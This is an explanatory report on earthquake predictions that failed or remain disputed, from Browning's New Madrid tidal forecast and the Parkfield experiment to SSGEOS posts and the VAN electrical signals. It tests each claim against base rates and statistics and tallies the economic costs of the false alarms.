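The predicted earthquake did not occur on 28 June, and the newspaper *Expreso* filled its front page with the words "NO PASO NADA" ("nothing happened"). Spence had disavowed the prediction earlier that month after an expected foreshock failed to appear. Filson worried that if Brady kept changing the date "he will eventually get a hit". Brady formally retracted the prediction on 20 July.

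### New Madrid: the tidal argument

Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. He sold a newsletter for $225 a year and charged $2,500 for a lecture. In the late 1980s he began telling business audiences that a damaging earthquake could strike the central United States around 3 December 1990. A series of great earthquakes had struck the region before, around New Madrid, Missouri, in the winter of 1811–12.

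The fullest account is a USGS report by Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues (1993), *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. Its lead author, William Spence, had earlier supported Brady. The report reprints the evaluation by a NEPEC working group, which had to piece the prediction together from Browning's talks, newsletters and interviews.

Browning argued that the pull of the Moon and Sun could set off an earthquake on a fault already close to failing. Early December 1990 combined three conditions for a strong tide: a full Moon on the 1st, the Moon's closest approach to Earth on the 2nd, and its farthest position north on the 3rd. He calculated the latitudes where the pull would be strongest, then looked there for places where seismologists already expected a large earthquake. He also believed that a 179-year tidal cycle had helped cause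 the earthquakes of 1811–12 and was about to repeat.

Tides do squeeze and stretch solid rock slightly, so the idea was not absurd. The working group found several problems with it:

- The December 1990 peak was less than 1% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964. No significant earthquake struck on either date.
- At New Madrid, the stress would be only about 0.3 millibars higher than at a peak in January 1988. Ordinary changes in air pressure often exceed that.
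- The cycle was closer to 177 years than 179. The earlier peak that matched December 1990 came at the end of 1813, well after the earthquakes that it had supposedly triggered.
- Careful studies had found little or no link between tides and earthquakes in general. The best global result amounted to about one earthquake in 80 following the fortnightly tides.

Even if tides trigger some earthquakes, a weak effect spread over thousands of earthquakes cannot identify a particular fault and date.

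Browning gave a 50% chance of an M6.5 to M7.5 earthquake at New Madrid between 1 and 5 December. The report gives the normal chance of an M7 there in any two days as about 1 in 60,000. Extending this to five days and to M6.5, with a b-value of 1, gives roughly 1 in 7,500. Browning's claimed probability was therefore nearly 4,000 times the base rate.

A single failure does not disprove a 50% forecast. But Browning also gave odds of around 50% each for an M8.2 in Tokyo and an M6.5 to M7.5 on the Hayward fault near San Francisco. His ally David Stewart used their conversations to calculate an 87% chance that at least one of the three earthquakes would happen. Stewart also wrote that Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north.

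No earthquake of M6 or more struck anywhere on Earth from 25 November to 10 December. At the 1980s rate of about 110 a year, the Poisson formula gives less than a 1% chance of a gap that long, though clustering makes such gaps somewhat more common. Browning's prediction failed during a period when almost any vague prediction of a strong earthquake would normally have come true.

### Browning's claimed record

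Many people took the prediction seriously because they believed Browning had been right before. An advertisement for a video of him, priced at $39 or $99, called his record "truly incredible". He said he had predicted the M6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake about ten days before it damaged San Francisco in October 1989.

A recording of that talk showed that Browning had said only that there would "probably be several earthquakes around the world, Richter 6-plus", and perhaps a volcanic eruption or two, around 16 October. He had not mentioned California. At 110 such earthquakes a year, the chance of at least one in any three-day period is about 60%.

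His other successes were no stronger. Mount St. Helens had been having small eruptions since March 1980, its side was bulging outward by two metres a day, and geologists were publicly warning of a major eruption when he told an audience in Oregon that it was likely to erupt within about a week. It did so six days later, on 18 May. The working group found no evidence that he had said anything beforehand about the earthquakes in California in 1971 and Nicaragua in 1972.

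Browning had, however, left one record that the working group could test, a handwritten list of "dates of geological danger" that he gave a client in 1985. The working group allowed three days on either side of each date for earthquakes and two for volcanoes. It then compared the number of events that fell inside these windows with the number expected if events occurred at random.

| What the working group counted | Expected by chance | Actual |
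|---|---|---|
| M6.5 or more worldwide, January 1986 to September 1990 | 10.6 | 12 |
| M6.5 or more worldwide, September 1985 to September 1990 | 13.7 | 14 |
| The same period, only latitudes 30 to 60 degrees north and south | 4.2 | 3 |
| Starts of volcanic eruptions, 1985 to 1989 | 7.9 | 4 |

Browning's windows covered 112 of 1,732 days and there were 164 earthquakes, so chance alone would put 164 × 112/1,732, or 10.6, inside them. A count of 12 or more would happen by luck more than a third of the time. The test favors Browning because it does not penalize him for rarely saying where the earthquakes would be.

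### How the alarm grew in Missouri

Stewart had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. He said he was not endorsing the prediction, but that "you can't ignore the batting record". Reporters could now present the story as a disagreement between scientists. In October 1990, two newspapers revealed that in the 1970s Stewart had promoted a psychic's failed prediction of an M8 earthquake in North Carolina.

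In May, an association of state emergency agencies had asked NEPEC to evaluate the prediction. The council at first refused because it saw no scientific merit in the prediction, as with most of the 300 or so others it had received since 1977. USGS requested a full review only on 20 September. Six days later, an M4.7 earthquake struck near Cape Girardeau, Missouri. The region had felt nearly twenty earthquakes of that size since 1900, but many people thought this one confirmed the prediction.

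The working group published its rejection on 18 October, about six weeks before the predicted date, but school closures continued to spread. Some districts closed because their state funding depended on attendance and they expected few pupils to come. In Missouri alone, up to 40,000 students missed school on 3 December. More than 30 television and radio vans with satellite dishes drove to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

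Spence and colleagues argue that scientists and officials unintentionally added to the alarm. Scientists kept saying that nobody can predict earthquakes but that a damaging one is always possible, and people took the second point to mean that Browning might be right. Emergency agencies handed out hundreds of thousands of preparedness leaflets, mostly without saying that the prediction was baseless. Memphis State University included a rebuttal with its leaflets, and Spence and colleagues had the impression that people around Memphis were calmer, but they called this impression subjective and did not try to measure public attitudes.

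### Japan: a dream, a date and a fall in bookings

The alarm of July 2025 began with *The Future I Saw*, a 1999 comic book that the Japanese manga artist Ryo Tatsuki based on a diary of her dreams. Its cover mentioned a great disaster in March 2011, and the book became famous after the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami struck that month. A new edition in 2021 described a disaster in July 2025, in which the seabed between Japan and the Philippines would burst open and cause a tsunami three times as high as the one in 2011. Readers focused on 5 July, a date that also appeared in the book.

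The 2011 match is less impressive than it seems, because the cover gave a month but did not mention an earthquake, a place or a magnitude, and the entry was one of many dreams. Judging it would require counting all the dated dreams and checking how many came true.

The rumour spread on social media in Japan, Hong Kong and elsewhere in East Asia in the spring of 2025. Airlines in Hong Kong cut flights to several smaller Japanese cities because bookings had fallen. Japan had about a third fewer visitors from Hong Kong in June than a year earlier, according to its national tourism organisation. That month Ryoichi Nomura, head of the Japan Meteorological Agency, called the prediction a hoax. He said nobody could yet predict an earthquake's date, place and size, and asked people not to act on the rumour. Tatsuki said she was not a prophet and distanced herself from the exact date.

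No great earthquake or tsunami struck on 5 July. At the rate since 1900, the chance of an M9 earthquake anywhere in the world on a given day is about 1 in 9,000, so a correct prediction would have been remarkable. Believers pointed to smaller or later events. A swarm of more than a thousand earthquakes had been shaking the Tokara Islands in south-western Japan since 21 June, and one of about M5.4 struck there on the 5th. An earthquake of that size is unsurprising during such a swarm, and it caused no tsunami.

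After an M8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, on 30 July, officials told about two million people in Japan to leave the coast. The largest waves in Japan were a little over a metre high. Some people said the earthquake fulfilled the dream, though it came 25 days late and about 4,000 kilometres from the place described. If any earthquake of M8 or larger, anywhere in the world, counted as a match, the chance of one during July was about 10%.

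### What the false alarms cost

Social scientists had worried about the harm a prediction could cause before any of these episodes. In the 1970s, J. Eugene Haas and Dennis Mileti of the University of Colorado interviewed hundreds of officials, business people, journalists and families in California. They warned that, without planning, the first credible prediction would "exact a very high price in economic dislocation and social disruption", according to Time's *Science*.

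In Peru, a rough estimate put the losses from reduced tourism at $100 million. Filson reported that property prices had fallen sharply and many who could afford it had left Lima for the weekend. However, Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found widespread anxiety but relatively little change in behaviour. Companies reviewed their emergency plans, and insurance coverage rose for a time. The two accounts are compatible if most people were frightened but could not afford to leave.

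Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day before 3 December and 50 a day afterwards. State emergency agencies spent $200,000, and one large Memphis hotel was about 15% full in a season when it normally sells out. Spence and colleagues put the total economic impact at many tens of millions of dollars. Some of the spending was useful, because the insurance covered a real long-term risk and some families were better prepared afterwards.

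Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, projected that the rumour could cost Japanese tourism about 560 billion yen, or nearly $4 billion. The actual loss may well be lower, since total foreign arrivals still rose in June and July.

These figures are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what people would have spent otherwise, but they show that a prediction with no scientific support can cause large losses.

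### SSGEOS: from a failed date to "sooner or later"

Hoogerbeets has sometimes made specific predictions. In February 2017 he said in a video that an earthquake of at least M8 would hit the western United States between 4 and 8 March, but none did. Snopes' *Dutch Earthquake 'Enthusiast' Claims to Predict Major Tremor* (2017) reported the prediction beforehand.

He became famous for a much vaguer tweet on 3 February 2023, "Sooner or later there will be a ~M 7.5 #earthquake in this region", referring to south-central Turkey, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. Three days later, earthquakes of M7.8 and M7.5 devastated southern Turkey and northern Syria. The tweet gained over 45 million views within days, according to The Skeptic's *Did earthquake guru Frank Hoogerbeets really foresee the disaster*.

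The tweet gave the right place and magnitude but no time limit. It said "sooner or later", so it would still have been true if the earthquake had come in 2060. The region contains major faults, and an M6.7 had struck to the north-east three years earlier, as GBH's *No, you can't predict earthquakes, the USGS says* (2023) pointed out. If he had added "within three days", the result would have been extraordinary. Assuming such an earthquake strikes the region once a century, the chance of one in a given three days is about 1 in 12,000.

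SSGEOS had warned in a separate post the day before that larger earthquakes were possible between the 4th and the 6th, "most likely up to mid or high 6 magnitude", with a small chance of something bigger around the 4th, as quoted by the technology news site Slashdot. The M7.8 released more than twenty times the energy of an M6.9. The chance of at least one earthquake of M6 or more somewhere in the world in those three days was about 68%. The two posts look like a full prediction only if someone combines the place from one with the dates from the other after the earthquake.

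### The Venezuela post and the odds of a match

On 24 June 2026 SSGEOS posted a picture of celestial bodies, with text that referred to the positions of the planets and the Moon over the next two days and to "potential for some stronger seismic activity". The post gave no place or magnitude. About 27 minutes later an M7.2 earthquake struck roughly 160 kilometres west of Caracas, followed within a minute by an M7.5. Claims that SSGEOS had predicted the disaster spread at once, according to The News International's *Factcheck* (2026).

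To estimate the chance of a match, one has to decide what "stronger" means. On its own Telegram channel, SSGEOS has used "stronger" for earthquakes of M5.5 or more. The worldwide rates from the start of this report, with values for M5.5 and M7.5 estimated from the Gutenberg–Richter relation, give these odds for a two-day post:

| Weakest earthquake that counts | Average per year worldwide | Chance within two days |
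|---|---|---|
| M5.5 | about 500 | 94% |
| M6 | 140 | 54% |
| M7 | 15 | 8% |
| M7.5 | about 5 | about 3% |

As SSGEOS uses its terms, then, the post was almost certain to come true. An earthquake as large as the one in Venezuela was much less likely, but among about 25 such posts, there would be an even chance that at least one was followed by an M7.5 earthquake within the stated two days.

The post allowed two days, so supporters would presumably have counted an earthquake 40 hours later as well, but the 27-minute gap made the match feel uncanny. The chance that an M7 or larger earthquake strikes somewhere in the world within 27 minutes of a given post is about 1 in 1,300. An account that posted once a day would see this about once every three and a half years.

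Scoring the method fairly would require counting every SSGEOS window, including those nobody shared, and there seems to be no such published count. The fact-checking company Logically looked at similar posts after the Turkish earthquake and found that most had not preceded any high-magnitude earthquake and that many covered vast areas that included major faults. SSGEOS noted on its own channel that no stronger earthquake had occurred in its window of 16 to 19 January. These examples show that the method produces false alarms, but they are not enough to calculate a success rate.

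The working group's test of Browning's dates would also suit SSGEOS. A tester would list all the windows in advance, calculate the share of days they cover, and compare that with the share of large earthquakes that fall inside them. If the windows cover 60% of days, about 60% of large earthquakes should fall inside them by chance.

SSGEOS also claims an 87% correlation between Venus and major earthquakes. That number means little unless we know how often Venus is in a qualifying position. If it qualifies on 87% of all days, about 87% of earthquakes will match even if Venus has no effect.

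There is no good physical reason to expect an effect from Venus's gravity either. Tidal force is proportional to an object's mass divided by the cube of its distance. Venus has about 66 times the mass of the Moon, but even at its closest it is more than 100 times as far away, so its tidal pull on Earth is less than a ten-thousandth of the Moon's. Browning's prediction relied on the far stronger tides of the Moon and Sun, and his dates did no better than chance.

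## Parkfield, California, 1985–2004: a prediction from regular intervals

Between rejecting Brady's prediction in 1981 and Browning's in 1990, NEPEC approved one by two USGS seismologists, William Bakun and Allan Lindh. They predicted with 95% confidence that an earthquake of about M6 would strike the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, California, before 1993. It was the first earthquake prediction the council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993).

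The earthquake struck in September 2004, nearly twelve years after the prediction window closed. It was about the predicted size and on the predicted stretch of fault, which scientists had by then surrounded with instruments. Parkfield therefore tested both the idea that large earthquakes recur at roughly regular intervals and the separate idea that measurable signs appear before a fault breaks.

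### Earthquakes that seemed to repeat

Parkfield is a ranching hamlet about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The San Andreas fault slides slowly to the north-west of it, without large earthquakes. To the south-east, the fault is locked and last broke in the great earthquake of 1857. A stuck patch about 25 kilometres long lies between these two sections. It ruptured in earthquakes of around magnitude 6 in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966.

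A characteristic earthquake is one that repeats an earlier earthquake on the same stretch of fault, with the same magnitude and sometimes the same starting point and direction of rupture. The best evidence for the idea at Parkfield came in 1979, when Bakun, of USGS, and Thomas McEvilly, of the University of California, Berkeley, compared recordings of the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. At one station the two recordings matched for about ten seconds. Each earthquake also had an M5.1 foreshock, 17 minutes 25 seconds before the mainshock in 1934 and 17 minutes 17 seconds before it in 1966.

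If the same patch of a fault keeps breaking in the same way, the plates should take about the same time to reload it. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) assumes a loading rate of 2.8 centimetres a year and a slip of 60 centimetres in each earthquake, which gives an earthquake about every 21 years.

### Five intervals and two kinds of spread

Bakun and Lindh started the series in 1857, because foreshocks of that year's great earthquake had probably struck near Parkfield.

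| Earthquake | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|
| 1881 | 24 |
| 1901 | 20 |
| 1922 | 21 |
| 1934 | 12 |
| 1966 | 32 |

The mean interval is 21.8 years. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual intervals typically fall from the mean, is

s = √[(2.2² + 1.8² + 0.8² + 9.8² + 10.2²) / 4] = 7.2 years

The standard error measures how precisely the average of five intervals estimates the long-run mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of intervals, or 7.2/√5 = 3.2 years.

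Bakun and Lindh's paper gives the mean interval as 21.9 ± 3.1 years and correctly labels the 3.1 as the "standard deviation of the mean", another name for the standard error. Anyone who overlooks the label and reads "every 22 years, give or take 3" will expect the next earthquake between about 1985 and 1991. But the next earthquake ends a single interval, so the relevant spread is the standard deviation of the intervals, 7.2 years. One standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 1981 to 1995. A 95% range must also allow for the uncertain mean and the tiny sample. If intervals follow a normal distribution, that range runs from about 1966 to 2010.

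### How 1934 dropped out

The published window is far narrower because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake. They noticed that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are almost exactly twice the average interval of about 22 years, so 1934 looked like an early earthquake in an otherwise regular series.

Their physical explanation was a model in which stress on the patch rises steadily until it reaches a fixed limit and the patch must break. An earthquake therefore cannot come late, but a nearby shock can occasionally set it off early. An M5.0 earthquake 55 hours before the 1934 mainshock was a plausible trigger because it ruptured towards the point where the mainshock would begin. Each earthquake releases the same amount of stress, so after an early one the patch starts from a lower level and takes longer to reach the limit. The next earthquake then arrives on the original schedule.

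The calculation had three steps:

1. Number the earthquakes from 1 (1857) to 6 (1966) and fit a straight line through the dates of all but the fifth. The result is date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number.
2. Extend the line to number 7, which gives January 1988.
3. Calculate the uncertainty. The five dates lie within about a year of the line on average. Extending the line to a new point raises the standard error to about 1.6 years, and with so few points a 95% range needs 3.18 standard errors. That makes 5.2 years either side.

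The upper end of the range, 1993.2, was reported as "before 1993". With the 1934 earthquake put back in, the line gives a predicted date of spring 1983, which had already passed, and the same procedure gives a 95% range of about 17 years on either side.

Later accounts quote different error ranges because several were circulating. *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1985) records NEPEC's November 1984 meeting and reprints the draft paper that its members saw.

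| Range | Where it appeared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1988.0 ± 1.8 | Draft paper, 1984 | Twice the typical distance of the five dates from the line |
| 1988 ± 4 | NEPEC's endorsement, November 1984 | Presented to the council as two standard deviations |
| 1988.0 ± 5.2 | Published paper, August 1985 | 95% range for the next date |

Bakun and Lindh put their most important caveat in the published paper's notes, where they call the significance of the 95% range "extremely limited" because it rests on so few earthquakes. They add that a separate analysis of long-term probabilities gives a 67% chance of the earthquake by spring 1993, a figure that received far less attention than the 95%. They also note that a Poisson model gives 31%.

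James Savage, also of USGS, criticized the prediction while the window was still open. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, calculated that a forecast without the special explanation for 1934 would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 percentage points, for 1985 to 1993. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, added that the 95% range should have been one-sided. Half of its 5% chance of error was for an earthquake that came too early, which everyone in 1985 knew had not happened. Assigning the full 5% to a late earthquake would have ended the window in October 1991.

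Savage objected mainly to the choice of explanation. Five of six dates will often fit a line well if the forecaster can choose which one to discard. Three weeks before the deadline, researchers at Santa Cruz made the related point that a series of fewer than about ten events can easily look more regular than it is, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Odds of Quake Put Too High, 3 Scientists Say* (1992).

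### NEPEC's endorsement

The council's members recognized the difficulties of judging predictions. At the 1984 meeting, Mark Zoback of Stanford remarked that cranks were easy to deal with but data were hard to evaluate. McEvilly, a council member whose work underlay the Parkfield case, warned that the council would have a conflict of interest if it both encouraged and judged predictions.

The members agreed that Parkfield had the best chance of a successful prediction in the country, and endorsed the prediction of an M6 earthquake there in 1988 ± 4 years. They added that the earthquake had "significant potential" to grow to M7.0–7.5 by rupturing farther to the south-east. They gave no probability for this, so nobody could later score it.

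### The instruments and the alert levels

With a predicted place and time window, scientists hoped to learn whether anything measurable happens in the last hours or days before an earthquake. Two observations from 1966 encouraged them. Visiting Japanese seismologists had seen fresh cracks along the fault twelve days before that year's earthquake, and an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before it. Both could mean that the fault had begun to slip slowly, though the draft paper pointed out that cracks appear in the valley's clay every spring as it dries.

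The USGS provided a million dollars for equipment and California matched it. By 1994, 21 networks were monitoring for signs of a coming earthquake and ten more were in place to record the shaking, according to *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994). Lasers measured distances of several kilometres to within a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock being squeezed by one part in a billion over a few hours. Other instruments tracked creep on the fault, water levels in wells, magnetic fields and radon.

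Scientists also agreed beforehand which readings would lead to a public warning. There were five alert levels, and the state's emergency office heard about only the top three. An earthquake of M4.5 or more near the 1966 starting point would trigger level A, the highest. The message would then give the M6 a 37% chance of striking within 72 hours.

At one earthquake every 21.9 years, the chance in any 72 hours is about 1 in 2,700, so the 37% given for level A was a probability gain of about 1,000. It was also several times higher than Jones's general figure of 6.5% for a larger earthquake after an M5 in southern California. Planners justified the difference by assuming that the Parkfield earthquake was due and might well have a foreshock, as in 1934 and 1966. There was little evidence for this. At NEPEC's July 1985 meeting (minutes also by Shearer, 1985), Jones calculated from local records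 alone that an M5 at Parkfield had an 80% chance of being followed by the characteristic earthquake within five days, and an M4 a 40% chance. She cautioned that the Parkfield sample might be too small to rely on.

### Two alerts and no earthquake

At 10:28 p.m. on 19 October 1992, an M4.7 earthquake struck under Middle Mountain, where the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had begun. It met the test for level A, and the emergency office warned seven counties, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). One state planner drove from Sacramento to Parkfield for what he called "an event of historic proportions". The M6 earthquake did not occur within the 72 hours.

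The prediction window closed on 31 December. A second level A alert followed in November 1993, 13 months after the first, although planners had expected such alerts to come 54 months apart on average. John Langbein and William Ellsworth of USGS suggested to the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the fault might be building towards a strong earthquake soon, but the earthquake came almost eleven years later.

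Two false alarms are weak evidence against the 37%. If it was correct, there was still a 40% chance that both alerts would fail.

### 28 September 2004

The M6.0 earthquake broke the expected stretch of fault and injured nobody. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) describes it as the best-recorded earthquake in the world up to that time. The rupture started in the south-east and ran north-west, the reverse of those in 1922, 1934 and 1966, and had no foreshock above M0, according to CISN, California's seismic monitoring network. These differences mattered for the experiment because an alert depended on activity at Middle Mountain, and nothing there warranted one.

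Two weeks after the earthquake, *Subtle Signs May Have Hinted at Earthquake* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) reported slow movements of the ground and deep water in the 24 hours before it, which some scientists thought might be precursors. Closer analysis in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field* (Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues, 2006) did not support this. Strain rate changed slightly at a few sites that day, but the changes were not significant and did not have the form expected of a fault starting to give way. Seconds before the rupture, strain was steady to about one part in a hundred billion.

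That result limits how large any preparatory slip could have been. Johnston and colleagues calculate that the final slip before the rupture began to spread rapidly covered a patch less than 30 metres across and was smaller than an M2.2 earthquake. Its seismic moment (slip multiplied by the area that slips and the stiffness of the rock) was less than 1/350,000 of the main earthquake's. Even if an instrument had detected it, a scientist would have had to distinguish it from the start of the many small earthquakes that stop almost at once.

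The limit is much looser for slow slip over several days, because the background noise in strain records grows over longer periods. Roeloffs and Langbein had worked out from the magnitude 4.7 earthquake of 1992 that the strainmeters would have missed the same slip if it had taken two or three days instead of seconds. A slow movement of that size before the 2004 earthquake is therefore hard to exclude, but it would have been useless for a warning.

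Bakun and Lindh had foreseen this outcome in their 1984 draft, which listed four scenarios. The worst of these for short-term prediction had no foreshocks and no creep, and they wrote that the earthquake would then probably strike without a warning. They also noted that nobody had reported foreshocks before the earthquakes of 1881, 1901 or 1922.

### Late, or never on a timetable?

The simplest rival to a timetable is the memoryless Poisson model, in which a long wait makes an earthquake no more likely. At a mean rate of one every 21.8 years, the chance of at least one in any eight years is

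1 − exp(−8/21.8) = 31%

and the chance of none in the 38 years from 1966 to 2004 is

exp(−38/21.8) = 17%

A wait of 38 years is unremarkable if earthquakes at Parkfield are memoryless, meaning that the chance of one doesn't depend on the time since the last. Under the straight-line calculation behind the 1985 window, a wait that long had a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The window was also more likely to pass without an earthquake under the memoryless model (69%) than under the headline prediction (5%) or the more cautious figure in the notes (33%).

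Some people blamed the delay on an earthquake of about M6.5 that struck Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, in May 1983 and may have eased the stress at Parkfield. Harris and Arrowsmith report estimates that it delayed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years, far too little to explain the wait until 2004. Two other simple rules also failed. If the wait for an earthquake depended on how much the fault slipped last time, the earthquake should have come sooner, because the fault had built up enough strain to repeat its 1966 slip long before 2004. Nor did a longer wait bring a larger earthquake, since the longest wait in the series ended in another M6.

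The memoryless model also fits the series poorly. It implies that the standard deviation of the intervals should be about as large as their mean, but with the 2004 earthquake included, the mean is 24.6 years and the standard deviation is 9.3. A memoryless process would produce six intervals at least this regular only about 1.4% of the time.

Parkfield's apparent regularity is weaker evidence because seismologists chose it from many fault sections for looking regular. Even if the chance of an earthquake did not depend on the time since the last one, one section in seventy would be expected to look this regular by luck. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the case for characteristic earthquakes rests largely on data selected in this way. Harris and Arrowsmith leave open the possibility that the timing is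 not random. The intervals may well be somewhat regular, but not nearly regular enough to justify an eight-year window with 95% confidence.

### A failed prediction and a successful measurement

Jackson and Kagan also deny that the 2004 earthquake was a late success. They argue that it differed in character from the predicted earthquake, and that the prediction was too vague to meet the accepted definition of one. The predicted magnitude, for example, was unclear. NEPEC endorsed an M6, Michael and Langbein describe the forecast as M5.5 to M6, and the 1966 earthquake, the model for the next one, measured M5.6 on the local scale then in use. At a b-value of 1, lowering the threshold from M6 to M5.5 roughly triples the number of earthquakes large enough to count.

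Critics also objected to concentrating instruments at Parkfield. During the wait for the predicted earthquake, two earthquakes of about M7 struck elsewhere in California, near large populations and in areas with far less equipment. Lynn Sykes, who chaired NEPEC when it endorsed the prediction, writes in *Intermediate- and long-term earthquake prediction* that he and others had wanted dense networks in several places, to have a reasonable chance of recording a precursor within a few decades.

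Supporters judge the experiment by what it recorded. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* refers to "the success of a two-decade scientific experiment". One station measured an acceleration of more than twice gravity, among the highest ever recorded, and the shaking varied greatly over short distances, which matters to engineers. The instruments also showed that the fault moved about as much after the earthquake as during it. Before 2004, officials had already used the Parkfield alert plan as a model for plans to respond to volcanic unrest at Long Valley and earthquakes in southern California.

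This defence is sound, but the prediction still failed. The instruments recorded the earthquake only because people kept them running for more than a decade after the deadline. Their most useful result for prediction was that a closely monitored M6 earthquake can occur with no detectable warning.

### Testing seismic gaps around the Pacific

Observing one fault section cannot settle whether large earthquakes recur at regular intervals, because each new data point takes decades. Researchers can get an answer sooner by testing the seismic gap hypothesis on many sections at once. The hypothesis holds that a stretch of plate boundary that has gone a long time without a large earthquake is more likely to have one soon than a stretch that ruptured recently. Japan's expectation of a great Tokai earthquake was based on the same reasoning.

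In 1979 William McCann and colleagues at Columbia University published a map that sorted 125 zones around the Pacific by their potential for a large earthquake. The map was based on the hypothesis that a large earthquake is more likely in zones that have gone a long time without one. Yan Kagan and David Jackson of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in 1991, after more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had struck the zones. They found that the long-quiet zones had stayed relatively quiet and the recently active ones had produced more than their share of the earthquakes, as expected if earthquakes cluster. Kagan and Jackson rejected the hypothesis with high confidence.

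Sykes disputes the view that large earthquakes cluster. He argues that only those that break the full depth of the brittle crust should recur at roughly regular intervals. He puts the threshold at about M5.9 on the San Andreas fault, which just includes Parkfield, and at about M7.5 where one plate dives beneath another, as around much of the Pacific. With b equal to 1, about two-thirds of earthquakes of M7 or more fall below M7.5, so a test that counts all of them could miss regular recurrence among the largest.

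Stuart Nishenko of the USGS largely met this objection in a later forecast, which gave nearly a hundred Pacific segments their own expected magnitudes and probabilities of rupture over the next 5, 10 and 20 years from 1989. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of segments that should rupture. For example, if each of 100 segments has a 10% chance, about ten should rupture, and there is only about a 2% chance that four or fewer will. Kagan and Jackson compared the expected and actual numbers in 1995, after five years. Too few earthquakes had occurred, and they rejected the forecast at the 95% level. In 2003, they and Yufang Rong tested the forecast over ten years and again found that it had predicted too many.

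The strongest evidence for such forecasts is the M6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. In 1983, Lindh gave a 45-kilometre stretch of the San Andreas fault a 47 to 83% chance of an M6.5 earthquake within 30 years, and the 1989 earthquake broke about 40 kilometres there. Other forecasts for the area differed widely. In 1988 an official working group gave a 30% chance of an M6.5 on a shorter stretch that overlapped only half of the eventual rupture. Savage calculated that if the group had applied the reasoning behind its low probabilities elsewhere, it would have given that stretch only a 5% chance of breaking before mid-1993.

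Official forecasts have since relaxed the regular-interval model by letting neighbouring segments break together and allowing for uncertainty in the average intervals. Jackson and Kagan point out that these changes also make the model harder to prove wrong, because it has more numbers to adjust. That may be acceptable for a 30-year forecast of the kind used in building codes, but it means the forecaster can say less about any particular decade.

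## Greece from 1981: the VAN electrical signals and the dispute over chance

In 1981, the physicists Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Konstantine Nomicos at the University of Athens began reporting weak electrical signals in the ground that they said came before earthquakes and showed where each would strike and how large it would be. Their method is known as VAN, after their initials.

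The VAN group sent out its predictions beforehand and later published a complete list for 1987 to 1989, so outsiders could test them. Several did and reached opposite conclusions from the same list. They disagreed about which earthquakes counted as hits and how many hits chance alone would produce in a country where earthquakes come in clusters.

### Signals in the ground

A VAN station measures the voltage between pairs of electrodes buried in the ground, some aligned north–south and others east–west. The VAN group ran up to 17 stations until 1989 and later nine. It looked for brief changes with frequencies below about 1 hertz, which it called seismic electric signals (SES). The group said that each station responds only to earthquakes from certain areas, so the station that records a signal indicates where the earthquake will occur, and that a stronger signal indicates a larger earthquake.

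The group proposes that charged defects in mineral crystals produce a current when stress on the rock reaches a critical level before an earthquake. Laboratory experiments show that some minerals emit electrical signals as they approach fracture. It is much less clear how such a current could reach a station 100 kilometres away. The French geophysicist Pascal Bernard calculated that signals as strong as those VAN reported could not have travelled so far from small earthquakes. The group replied that he had assumed evenly layered rock, whereas faults conduct electricity well and could carry the current.

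Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, argued that a proposed precursor without a proven record should at least be physically plausible. Its location should relate sensibly to the earthquake's, and it should have some demonstrated link to stress or strain and also appear during the earthquake itself, when stress changes most abruptly. He concluded that VAN met none of these conditions.

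Some signals may not have come from rock. In 1998 Pham and colleagues linked one of the VAN group's signals to digital radio transmissions from a military base. The group said its criteria could distinguish such noise from a true seismic electric signal, but in 2002 Pham's team reported that the criteria did not exclude it.

The case for VAN depends mainly on its record, because even a signal nobody can explain would be useful if it reliably came before earthquakes. In 1984 the group claimed a one-to-one correspondence, in which every sizeable earthquake followed an SES and every SES led to an earthquake between 6 and 115 hours later. It later made the more modest claim that it could predict earthquakes larger than M5 to within 100 kilometres and 0.7 magnitude units, between several hours and a few weeks ahead. Seiya Uyeda, a Japanese geophysicist who supported VAN, credited it with predicting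 six of eight earthquakes of M5.5 or more between 1984 and September 1995. The method also missed the damaging Athens earthquake of 1999. Kokubu and Sudo write in *Was the Athens earthquake of 1999 different from the earthquakes predicted* that the group gave no warning because it had recorded no signal.

### What the telegrams stated

The group sent its predictions to the Greek authorities by telegram. The most closely studied list runs from 1 January 1987 to 30 November 1989 and contains 32 predictions. *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* (Mulargia and Gasperini, 1992) uses 29 of them. It excludes two because they gave no magnitude, and one because it was for an earthquake so small that the catalogue might not include every earthquake that matched.

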